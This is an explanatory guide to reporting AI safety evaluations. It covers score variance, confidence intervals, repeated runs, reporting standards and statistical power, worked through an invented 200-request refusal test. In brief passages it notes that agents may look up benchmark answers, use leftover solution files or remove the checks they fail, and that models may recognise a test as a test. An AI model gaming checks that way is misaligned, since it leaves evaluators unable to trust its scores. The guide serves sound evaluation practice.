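# How to report an AI safety evaluation: confidence intervals, repeated runs, seeds and reproducibility

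## What an evaluation score is and why it changes when the test is repeated

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves where harm is possible. It might measure how often a chatbot helps with dangerous requests, or whether an agent (a model that uses tools to act over many steps) can break into a computer network. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and governments have begun to require these evaluations. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), the European Union was the first jurisdiction to do so, for general-purpose models that present systemic risk.

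Evaluators usually report the result as one number, such as "the model complied with 8% of harmful requests". The number would probably change a little if the same team ran the test again, and it might change a lot if another team wrote the requests or chose the software. Readers need some idea of how large these changes would be to judge the 8%.

### From one request to a score

In an invented example, a team wants to know how often a language model complies with harmful requests it should refuse. The team writes 40 requests and words each one in five ways, which gives 200 items. An item is one question, request or task. The five variants of a request form a cluster, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the other four.

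For each item, the team's software puts the request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the response is complete. A grader, which can be a program, a person or a second language model, then records 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused. One attempt at one item is a trial, and one trial for each of the 200 items makes a run. The score is the average of the 200 ones and zeros. In this run the model complied with 16 requests, so its failure rate is 16/200, or 8%.

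### What can change the score

The choice of items is easy to overlook because the list stays fixed once the team has written it. Another team with the same brief would have written 40 other requests, some of them easier to refuse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one with 50 right and the other with 52. Even if rerunning the test never changed either model's answers, a new set of 100 questions would typically move either count by about five, so the lead of two is no evidence that one model is better.

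The model's random sampling changes the score even when the items stay the same. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and a number called a seed starts the random number generator. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusals are inconsistent across seeds and temperatures. Small differences grow in agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread, because the servers' arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

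Some models' scores vary much more between runs than others'. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on web applications, ran its full evaluation three times. The scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.004, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The gap of 0.001 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was therefore noise. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but a sixfold difference is a good reason not to use one model's error bar for another.

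The serving software can also change the score. An outside team often reaches a model through a company that runs it on its own servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sent the same science questions to the same open models through different companies and got different scores. Some companies returned rate-limit errors or cut-off responses, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers, which lowered the scores. In a refusal test, a bad connection could instead make the model look safer, because an empty response is not compliance.

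An agent's score also depends on its environment, meaning the files, programs, machines and resource limits it works with. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits with everything else held constant. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones, partly because strict limits killed programs at the first brief spike in memory use. Generous limits also let agents try approaches that tight limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages, so the limits partly determined what the test measured.

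The grader can affect the score more than any of this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark and divided the variance of the average score (the square of its standard deviation) among its causes. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the variation came from the borderline rest. The same applies to a refusal test with a low failure rate. If a stricter grader counted six more responses as compliance, the 8% failure rate would become 11%.

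The random seed used in training can also change the score, but this matters only when the test evaluates a training method rather than a finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models further on the same data and with the same settings, but with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Randomness in the model's responses contributed to that gap, but anyone who claims that a method makes models safer still has to train several models with it.

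### Which quantity the score estimates

The 8% can estimate either the failure rate on these 200 requests or the failure rate on requests of this kind. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the quantity that a number is meant to estimate. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider set of similar questions.

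The choice decides which variation counts. Suppose one model always complies with the same 16 requests and always refuses the other 184. Every run gives exactly 8%, and the failure rate on these 200 requests is known after one run. Suppose a second model has an 8% chance of complying with each request. Its runs would mostly give between 9 and 23 compliances, and the team would need many of them to pin the rate down. For requests of this kind, though, one run leaves the two models equally uncertain. With the first model the luck lies in which requests the team happened to write, and with the second it lies in the sampling. In general the two add up:

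total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

Repeated runs shrink only the part within items. More items shrink both.

Wang argues that a fixed list is the right target only when its particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. A safety team might have such a list, for example of known attacks that a new model must block. Most safety claims also cover requests that nobody has written yet. For these claims, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. This is a convenient assumption, not a description of how people write tests. One team made up the 40 requests, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether real users would ask similar things.

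### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance. For a score made of ones and zeros, with a proportion p of ones among n independent items, the simple formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because n sits under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by government bodies that test AI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors (7.4 points) to each side, from about 76% to 90%. The institute gives 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson's method, a more accurate one when there are few items or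 the score is near 0% or 100%. With either interval, a second model that scores 87% has no clear lead.

The "95%" means that if many teams repeated the whole study with new questions and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The institute's post describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, which is a little too optimistic. Both the original score and the repeat's score vary by chance, so the repeat's score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

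For the refusal test, the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from 4.2% to 11.8%. That interval is probably too narrow if it is meant to describe requests of this kind in general, because 40 clusters of similar requests provide less information than 200 unrelated ones.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for random error, which varies between repetitions, but not for bias, which shifts the score in the same direction every time. Suppose the grader counts any response that opens with a warning as a refusal, even when dangerous instructions follow. Every run then misses the same compliances, and a hundred runs produce a narrow interval around a compliance rate that is too low. The AAIMES Network post warns of this kind of mistake in automated refusal counts and recommends having people check a sample. Adding test items does not help either.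 In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same size.

A score can also be precise and unbiased and still measure the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which anyone can download. Its developer, Meta, tested how readily it complied with requests for harmful content, but did not account for users who cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A low failure rate in that test is therefore weak evidence about the model's risk once it is public. This is a problem of validity, and spotting it requires knowledge of the threat. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) asks first whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity and then, as a separate question, how far anyone can trust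 the results.

### Repeating a run and reproducing a result

When a team reruns its own test, it keeps its items, grader, provider and machines, so the second run mainly shows the effect of the model's random choices. Reproduction is a harder check, in which another team works from the report and the released material to see whether its result agrees within the stated uncertainty. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reserves "reproducible" for work with the same data and tools and uses "replicable" for work with new data. In these terms, a second team reproduces the result if it reuses the 200 requests and replicates it if it writes 200 new ones.

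Anthropic began its experiment with resource limits after it failed to reproduce the public leaderboard's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although both followed the benchmark's resource specifications. Anthropic's machines stopped a program as soon as it exceeded its limit, while the leaderboard's machines let it exceed the limit temporarily. Rerunning the test only on Anthropic's machines would not have revealed this difference. Scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and prompts, cause larger gaps. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on one coding benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

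Reports often omit such details. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 255 machine-learning papers in which 85% of attempts to reproduce the results succeeded when the original authors helped, and 4% when they did not reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, so the difference probably overstates the value of the missing information.

### How the concern with error bars arose

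*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls the variation between repeated trials "an old lesson". Researchers met the problem in deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings and different seeds, then averaged the results in two groups of five. The averages differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson's team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that three to ten runs were still usual. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games, and their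 results suggested that at least one published ranking was the wrong way round. In these reinforcement learning studies, a "run" means training a new model, so the findings apply most directly to claims about training methods.

Conferences responded with checklists. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made authors complete one in 2019. According to Pineau and colleagues, authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. The current guidance, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Researchers testing language models were late to adopt error bars. In November 2024 Miller found them "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests,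 with the Llama 3 report as a recent exception, and gave formulas for computing them. In February 2026 Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers on agents still ran each task only once.

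## The minimum a safety evaluation should report

A score such as 8% means little until the reader knows which model the team tested, under what conditions, and who decided what counted as a failure. Conferences wrote checklists for machine-learning papers in general, and since 2025 researchers and government institutes have written similar lists for AI model evaluations. All these lists are voluntary, and they differ in which evaluations they cover.

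### Who has written reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list. It is a standard for model reports, which developers publish alongside new models. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, although much of it would suit other risks too. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. Information counts only if it appears in the model report, so a developer gets no credit for details given only in the benchmark's original paper. The criteria cover only reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed evaluation if the report gives outsiders enough detail to notice the flaws.

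NIST's guidance is broader and less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST's draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's news page still listed no final version in early December. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices. Under the draft, evaluators would define their objective, document their settings, quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The draft lists the release of transcripts (full records of what the model received and produced) as an emerging practice.

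The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network) is the group of government institutes behind the Canadian post on what evaluators should share. It built on this draft and published its *Best Practice* in July 2026. This is the network's first such guide, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

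The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It doesn't cover tests of refusals and other safeguards, propensity tests (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), evaluations of agents, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with, say, a web search. Much of safety work falls into these groups, as does the invented test with 200 harmful requests. The network notes that many of the guide's practices also suit agents, and UK AISI expects later guides to pay particular attention to agents. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers uplift studies.

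The Canadian post for the AAIMES Network gives general guidance for evaluators of every kind. Zhu and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 for evaluations of agents. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the checklist requires reporting a benchmark's limitations, what the designers did about them, and how to interpret the results.

### The claim and the items

A report should start with the claim the test is meant to support. For the refusal test, the claim might be that the model refuses plainly worded harmful requests. If the report doesn't state this, readers may assume a much stronger claim, such as that the model is of no use to criminals.

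Under STREAM, a report must at least name the capability being tested and describe the threat: who the attacker is, how they would misuse the model, and what help they would need from it. To satisfy STREAM fully on this point, the report must also give the scores that would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and state whether the team chose those scores before testing. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, in which undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. Without this explanation, a reader can't tell whether a score of 55% is reassuring. A team that picks the threshold after seeing the result can make almost any score look reassuring.

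The team should also state who wrote the items and what form the answers take, and give at least one example with a note on whether it is typical. If the team used only part of a longer test, it should explain how it chose that part, because a subset of unusually hard questions would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings until a test works properly. The International Network tells them to do this on different items from the ones they report, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Its rule of thumb is to keep 20–30% of the items for the final test, though a very large test could spare more. In the refusal test, that would leave 40 to 60 of the 200 requests. The five variants of a request would have to stay together, because a team that has tuned its prompt on one variant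 has in effect seen the other four. With 50 items, the simple standard error would be 3.8 percentage points instead of 1.9. Readers could not detect this larger error from a report that gives only the size of the whole benchmark.

### The model and the conditions of the test

A model's public name is not enough to identify it. Developers sometimes test an earlier version than the one they release, and earlier versions are often less capable. STREAM therefore requires evaluators to state which version they tested and whether it is identical to the released one. If it is not, a full answer includes an estimate of the difference. The test date also matters when evaluators use the model through another company's servers, because that company can change how it runs the model.

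The report should also include the prompts, sampling settings and token limits. The International Network asks evaluators to document and justify the temperature and to report, alongside the results, how much reasoning effort they allowed. Token limits matter because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a dangerous answer may fail a test that it would pass with a higher limit, and the reader would mistake this for a lack of knowledge.

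For an agent, the report has to describe the scaffold, the tools and the environment. Under STREAM, an open-source scaffold only needs to be named. Without these details, an agent's score can hardly be compared with any other, given the gaps that Epoch AI found between scaffolds. The report should also state separately whether the agent had internet access. The network warns that models may look up a benchmark's answers online, find solution files left in the environment, or remove the checks that they fail. Readers who don't know what the agent could access can't tell whether it solved the tasks or used one of these shortcuts.

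Safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model, can change what a low score means. If a model with active safeguards does badly on a test of weapons knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to show knowledge that an attacker could reach by getting past the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model with and without its safeguards. A team that has only one of these results should not guess the other, because safeguards don't always lower scores. On two chemical and biological tests they mention, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals had also damaged the model. A refusal test measures the safeguards themselves, so the report should state whether the score is for the model alone or for the model plus its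 filters.

Elicitation, the effort a team puts into drawing out a capability, is harder to summarize in one line. It includes trying other prompts, giving the model tools, training it further on similar tasks and attempting to break its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques raised a model's score to rival that of much larger models. A failed task therefore shows that this team could not get the model to do it, and the reader needs to know how hard the team tried. STREAM's minimum is a list of the methods. For attempts to get past safeguards, a full answer also includes how thorough they were, for example in hours of work. The network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and dropped, which also shows whether they stopped as soon as they had a convenient result.

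### The grader

Readers need to know who or what marked the responses, by what rules, and how often a second grader agreed. For human graders, STREAM covers their qualifications, their number, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. For a language model grader, it covers the model's name, any changes to it, and its instructions. The name matters because language models can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously, according to research that McCaslin and colleagues cite.

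The standards differ on checking an automated grader. The International Network tells evaluators to compare the grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. A team that made no such comparison can still earn full credit under STREAM by explaining why. This is reasonable for a disclosure standard, but full credit on this criterion does not show that the grader works.

A small check of the grader can also mislead when failures are rare. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, experts re-mark a random 10% of the responses, which would be 20 responses in the refusal test. Suppose the grader had wrongly marked four compliant responses as refusals, so the true count was 20 and the failure rate was 10%. A random sample of 20 would miss all four about two times in three. The team would do better to have people read all 200 responses, and the report should give the sample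 size either way.

### The numbers

Readers can work out at least a simple standard error from the score and the number of items, but not from the score alone.

Readers need the number of trials per item to know whether the team could have seen the model change its answers. The International Network tells evaluators to run several trials per item and document how many, but lets them choose the number according to their budget. STREAM doesn't set a number either, and requires reporting the number of runs only for full credit. Researchers at Princeton University, who run each task five times, argue that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of one setting among many. They reason that a developer can work on the tasks an agent always fails, but can't do this if the failures move from task to task between runs. One run of the refusal test can't show whether its 16 compliances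 would recur on the same items or move to others.

The method used to combine repeated trials can change the result greatly. Suppose the model has an 8% chance of complying with each request on each trial, and the team runs five trials per request. The average failure rate is about 8%. If a request counts as a failure when the model complies at least once, the rate is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. If it counts only when the model complies in three or more of the five trials, the rate is about 0.5%. The 34% figure is closest to how often a persistent attacker would succeed, and the 8% figure is closest to how often a single attempt would. A second model that always complied with the same 8% of requests and always refused the rest would score 8% by every method.

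Each of the standards calls for an interval or a similar measure of uncertainty but says little about how to compute it. This omission matters even in STREAM's own sample answers. One gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for what appears to be the same result. If that is the spread between runs, the interval should extend about 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points, to each side, which is very close to the 5.2 points in the sample. The interval would then cover only the variation between runs on a fixed set of questions, and one that also covered the choice of questions would be wider. Readers can discover this only by doing the calculation themselves. In another publication, NIST AI 800-3, NIST makes the related argument that evaluations are sounder when evaluators state the statistical model they use. One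 sentence in the report would be enough, such as "the interval treats the 40 groups as a sample of possible requests".

The last numbers to report are exclusions and failed runs. Suppose ten of the 184 apparent refusals were empty responses caused by a bad connection. If the team counts them as refusals, the failure rate is 8.0%. If it drops them, the rate is 16/190, or 8.4%. If it repeats them and the model complies every time, the rate is 13%. The team should also report responses it dropped because graders disagreed about them. In a refusal test these are likely to be the borderline cases, where Messing found most of the variation in safety ratings. The reader needs to know how many responses the team excluded, why, and whether it settled the rule before it saw the scores.

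### Released material and conflicts of interest

Even a complete report can leave readers unable to check it. Results for each item would let them compute a different interval or compare a second model on the same requests. Transcripts would let them look for failures that are not counted in the score. Researchers at Princeton University examined transcripts from a test of customer-service agents and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which could not be seen from the final scores. The International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version, but it does not tell them to publish any of this.

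Conflicts of interest get the least attention. The minimum in the Canadian post for the AAIMES Network says that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the company that built or deployed the model. An evaluator may work for that company, receive money from it, or depend on it for access to the next model. These ties don't make a result wrong, but readers need to know about them to judge how much an independent test would add. STREAM covers the subject only indirectly, through graders' affiliations and the developer's part in building a test.

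### Which standard asks for which field

In the table, "required" marks a field that evaluators must or should report or document. "Recommended" marks a field that they should consider, or that counts only toward full credit under STREAM. "Absent" marks a field that the document does not name.

| Field | Network's guide | Canadian post | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and claim | Required | Required | Required |
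| Items and subset | Required | Items required; subset absent | Items required; choice of subset recommended |
| Model version | Required | Required | Required |
| Date of the test | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Prompts and sampling settings | Required | Required | Required; temperature recommended |
| Token limits | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Scaffold and environment | Absent (agents out of scope) | Recommended, in general terms | Required |
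| Safeguards on or off | Required | Absent | Required |
| Elicitation effort | Required | Absent | Required |
| Grader and its validation | Required | Required | Required; agreement figure recommended |
| Numbers of items and trials | Trials required; items recommended | Absent | Items required; runs recommended |
| How trials are combined | Required | Required | Required |
| Interval | Required | Required | Required |
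| Method behind the interval | Absent | Absent | Recommended for unusual choices |
| Exclusions and failed runs | Required | Absent | Excluded questions recommended; failed runs absent |
| Artifacts | Absent (logs kept, not released) | Recommended | Absent, apart from one example item |
| Conflicts of interest | Absent | Required | Absent, apart from some affiliations |

The first column makes the network's reporting guidance look stricter than it is. The network wrote a guide to running evaluations, so most of its entries concern an evaluator's own records. The guide calls for reporting, rather than documenting, only a few things, including the purpose, the reasoning effort and the uncertainty. NIST's draft overlaps with the rows on purpose, settings, trials, uncertainty and artifacts. An evaluator could follow any one of these documents exactly and still leave out something that readers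 need, most obviously the date and the method used to calculate the interval.

### Cost, rigidity and gaming

The most common objection to a long list is that it takes too much time and money. Most fields take little work to fill in, because they record decisions the team has already made, such as the temperature or the model version. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all their criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. They also argue that a template can save time for safety teams, who often work to tight commercial deadlines. Running the evaluation can require far more time and money than reporting it. Five runs of the refusal test take 1,000 trials instead of 200, and expert graders are expensive. The International Network says it does not know which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

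The Canadian post for the AAIMES Network argues that evaluators should disclose more when a system could do more harm. France's evaluation institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, suggests starting from the decision the test will inform, running light tests first, and going deeper only if they find something. Both are sensible ways to limit testing, but they are weaker reasons for leaving fields blank in a report. "One trial per item, and nobody checked the grader" takes almost no effort to write and gives the reader more information than a blank field. STREAM accepts this kind of disclosure in places. For example, a team that did not try alternative test conditions can say so and explain why without losing credit.

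A fixed form can also suit an evaluation badly. A confidence interval makes sense for 200 requests, but not for an expert who spends a week looking for a single way past a model's safeguards and finds one. McCaslin and colleagues do not consider STREAM sufficient for this kind of expert testing or for uplift studies, and they expect to revise it. The Canadian institute likes templates but wants them to stay flexible, because rigid ones could hold back new methods and encourage gaming. However, flexibility can let evaluators skip awkward fields by calling them irrelevant. A short set of required fields, where evaluators can answer "not applicable" if they give a reason, would avoid most of both problems.

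Gaming is the most serious of the three objections. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent developers from giving vague answers by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two real model reports with a late draft of their form, then clarified the wording. These steps make empty answers easier to spot, but they don't prevent false answers or stop a team from running six versions of a test and reporting the most flattering one. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests, which a more detailed form would not have stopped. Registering plans before testing, releasing logs and having the tests repeated independently are better protection.

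Some fields, such as the items in a weapons test or the method that broke a safeguard, could help an attacker. For these, the Canadian institute proposes giving the public general information, governments and other trusted bodies more detail, and the developer full details of any weakness. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and the report includes a statement from that body. This answers the objection as long as the public version states that something was left out and who has seen it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether information was withheld for security or is missing for another reason.

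### A core list and a full list

The core list below has ten fields. The right-hand column fills them in for the refusal test, with invented details where the example had none.

| Core field | The refusal test |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model complies with plainly worded harmful requests of this kind. The team set no pass mark in advance. |
| Items | 200 requests: 40 that the team wrote, each in five wordings. The team used all 200 and tuned nothing on them. One example appears in the report, without its dangerous details. |
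| Model and date | Model A, version of 1 October 2026, identical to the released version. The team tested it on 3 November 2026 through the developer's own servers. |
| Settings | No system prompt (standing instructions to the model), temperature 1, at most 1,000 tokens per response, no tools. |
| Safeguards and effort | All safeguards on. The team made no attempt to get past them. |
| Grader | Language model B, with a rubric that the report includes. Nobody checked its marks. |
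| Trials | One per item. The score is the plain average. |
| Result | 16 of 200, or 8.0%. The 95% interval runs from 4.2% to 11.8%. It treats the items as independent and is probably too narrow, because they come in 40 groups. |
| Exclusions | None. No errors or empty responses. |
| Interests | The team is independent of the developer, which gave it free access to the model. |

A team could write this in 15 minutes, and readers would learn the test's two biggest weaknesses, which are that it was run only once and that nobody checked the grader. If the evaluation tests an agent, the minimum also includes the scaffold and environment, because the score has no clear meaning without them.

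The full list is for evaluations that inform a decision to release a model or that support a claim about severe harm. It adds:

- how the team wrote or selected the items, and which of them it used for tuning
- the scaffold's version, the tools, the resource limits and any internet access
- every prompt and setting that the team tried, the hours it spent, and the results under other conditions
- results with and without safeguards
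- the grader's exact instructions, and a figure for its agreement with people
- results for each item, the variation between runs, and the worst outcome as well as the average
- a human baseline or another point of comparison, with its own sample size and interval
- any sign in the transcripts that the model recognised the test as a test
- the version of the code, where the logs are, and who has seen the parts that the public can't
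- what finding would make the team withdraw its conclusion, who disagreed with it, and how long reviewers had before the release

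## Deciding how many items and how many runs

Suppose the team behind the refusal test can pay for 1,000 trials. It could run each of its 200 requests five times, or write another 800 requests and run all 1,000 once. The better choice depends on what the team wants to estimate and how much it costs to write and check a new request.

### What more items and more trials each reduce

For n items with K trials each, the standard error follows from

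SE² = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

The between-item variance measures how much the model's compliance rate differs from one request to another. The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate on a single request. A request the model always refuses adds nothing to this average, and a request it refuses half the time adds the most. The formula treats the items as independent, so a test with groups of similar requests needs a correction, which a later section covers.

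Suppose the between-item variance in the refusal test is 0.04 and the within-item variance is 0.0336. Together they make 0.0736, which is 0.08 × 0.92, the variance of a single result when the overall rate is 8%. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Trials per request | Total trials | Error for requests of this kind | Error for these 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.92 | 1.30 |
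| 2 | 400 | 1.69 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | | 1.41 | 0 |

Five trials per request require five times as many runs as one trial, but reduce the error for requests of this kind by only a fifth. More trials can't bring it below 1.41 points, because the team still has only 200 requests. With 1,000 different requests and one trial each, the error would be 0.86 points. If the team cares only about these 200 requests, between-item variance doesn't contribute to the error, and only repeated trials can reduce it.

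A common mistake is to treat 200 requests with five trials each as 1,000 independent results. That also gives 0.86 points, but the correct figure is 1.53. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 99 programming problems, each run five times. For the typical model, treating every run as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems of the same kind, and about twice as wide as it should have been for conclusions about those 99 alone.

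Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the within-item variance, unless the team wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. If a model has an 8% chance of complying with each request, always picking its most likely response could turn all 200 results into refusals, and the test would miss failures that users would see at normal settings. Setting the temperature to zero can also increase the between-item variance, which repeated runs can't reduce. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Where the answer is a single token, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for that token, which removes the within-item variance without changing the model's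 behaviour.

### When extra trials are worth their cost

Repetition helps more when the model changes its answer often. In an example by Miller, where the chance of success again varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second trial per question cuts the variance by a third and unlimited trials cut it by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition helped much less. They ran 16 models, and on average about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model. They used a low temperature, 0.3, and tasks that need only one response, so repetition can probably narrow the interval more for agents and for models at their usual settings. For the refusal test, unlimited repetition would narrow it by 26%.

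If new items were free, one trial each on as many items as possible would always give the most precise estimate for items of that kind. New items are rarely free, since someone has to write them, check them and keep them out of training data. Zhou and colleagues give the number of trials that makes the best use of a fixed budget:

best K = √[(within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a trial)]

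In the refusal test, the ratio of the variances is 0.84, so five trials per request are best when a new request costs about as much as 30 trials. A question that a virologist has to write and a colleague has to check can easily cost more than that, while a new wording of an old request may cost almost nothing. The exact number of runs matters little. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a team that used five runs would get an interval only 1.3% wider than the best possible one if items were ten times more expensive than it had assumed, and 9% wider if they were ten times cheaper.

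### How large a difference the test can detect

Many safety evaluations compare two models, for instance to check that an update has not weakened the refusals. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. When both models take the same items, the number of items they need is

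n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose an old model and a new one disagree on 10% of the requests. On 7% only the new model complies, and on 3% only the old one does, so the new model's failure rate is 4 points higher. The difference on each request is 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0984 / 0.0016, or about 480 requests. With only 200, the developer has about a 44% chance of detecting the increase, and would more often than not report "no significant increase in harmful compliance". The smallest increase the developer could detect with 200 requests and 80% power is about 6 points.

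Smaller differences need many more items. A 2-point difference with the same rate of disagreement takes about 1,950. The team also has to guess the rate of disagreement from a pilot or an earlier test. If the models disagree on 20% of items instead of 10%, a 4-point difference takes about 970 items. Miller works through a similar case with a 3-point difference and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Zhou and colleagues had 99 problems and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

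Extra trials help more in a comparison than in an estimate of one model's failure rate. The same items tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between items cancels out when the team subtracts one model's result from the other's, but the randomness in each model's responses does not. Wang measured both sources of variation for many pairs of models and found that the randomness in the responses was usually larger. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running ten trials per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

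### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs. They collected 60,000 trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's attempts, by running twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests grade each solution. The configurations combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. The standard deviation across each configuration's ten runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

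At temperature zero the standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and no agent's was lower than at the temperature its developer recommends. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B matched for the first 93 tokens, then worded the next step of their reasoning slightly differently. One run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Temperature zero also changed the average being measured for one model. DeepSWE-preview's average with the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's stayed at about 64%.

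Bjarnason and colleagues calculated from the median standard deviation that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. For the 1-point improvement, the least variable agent would need 8 runs and the most variable one 51. Many published improvements are of this size and are based on one run.

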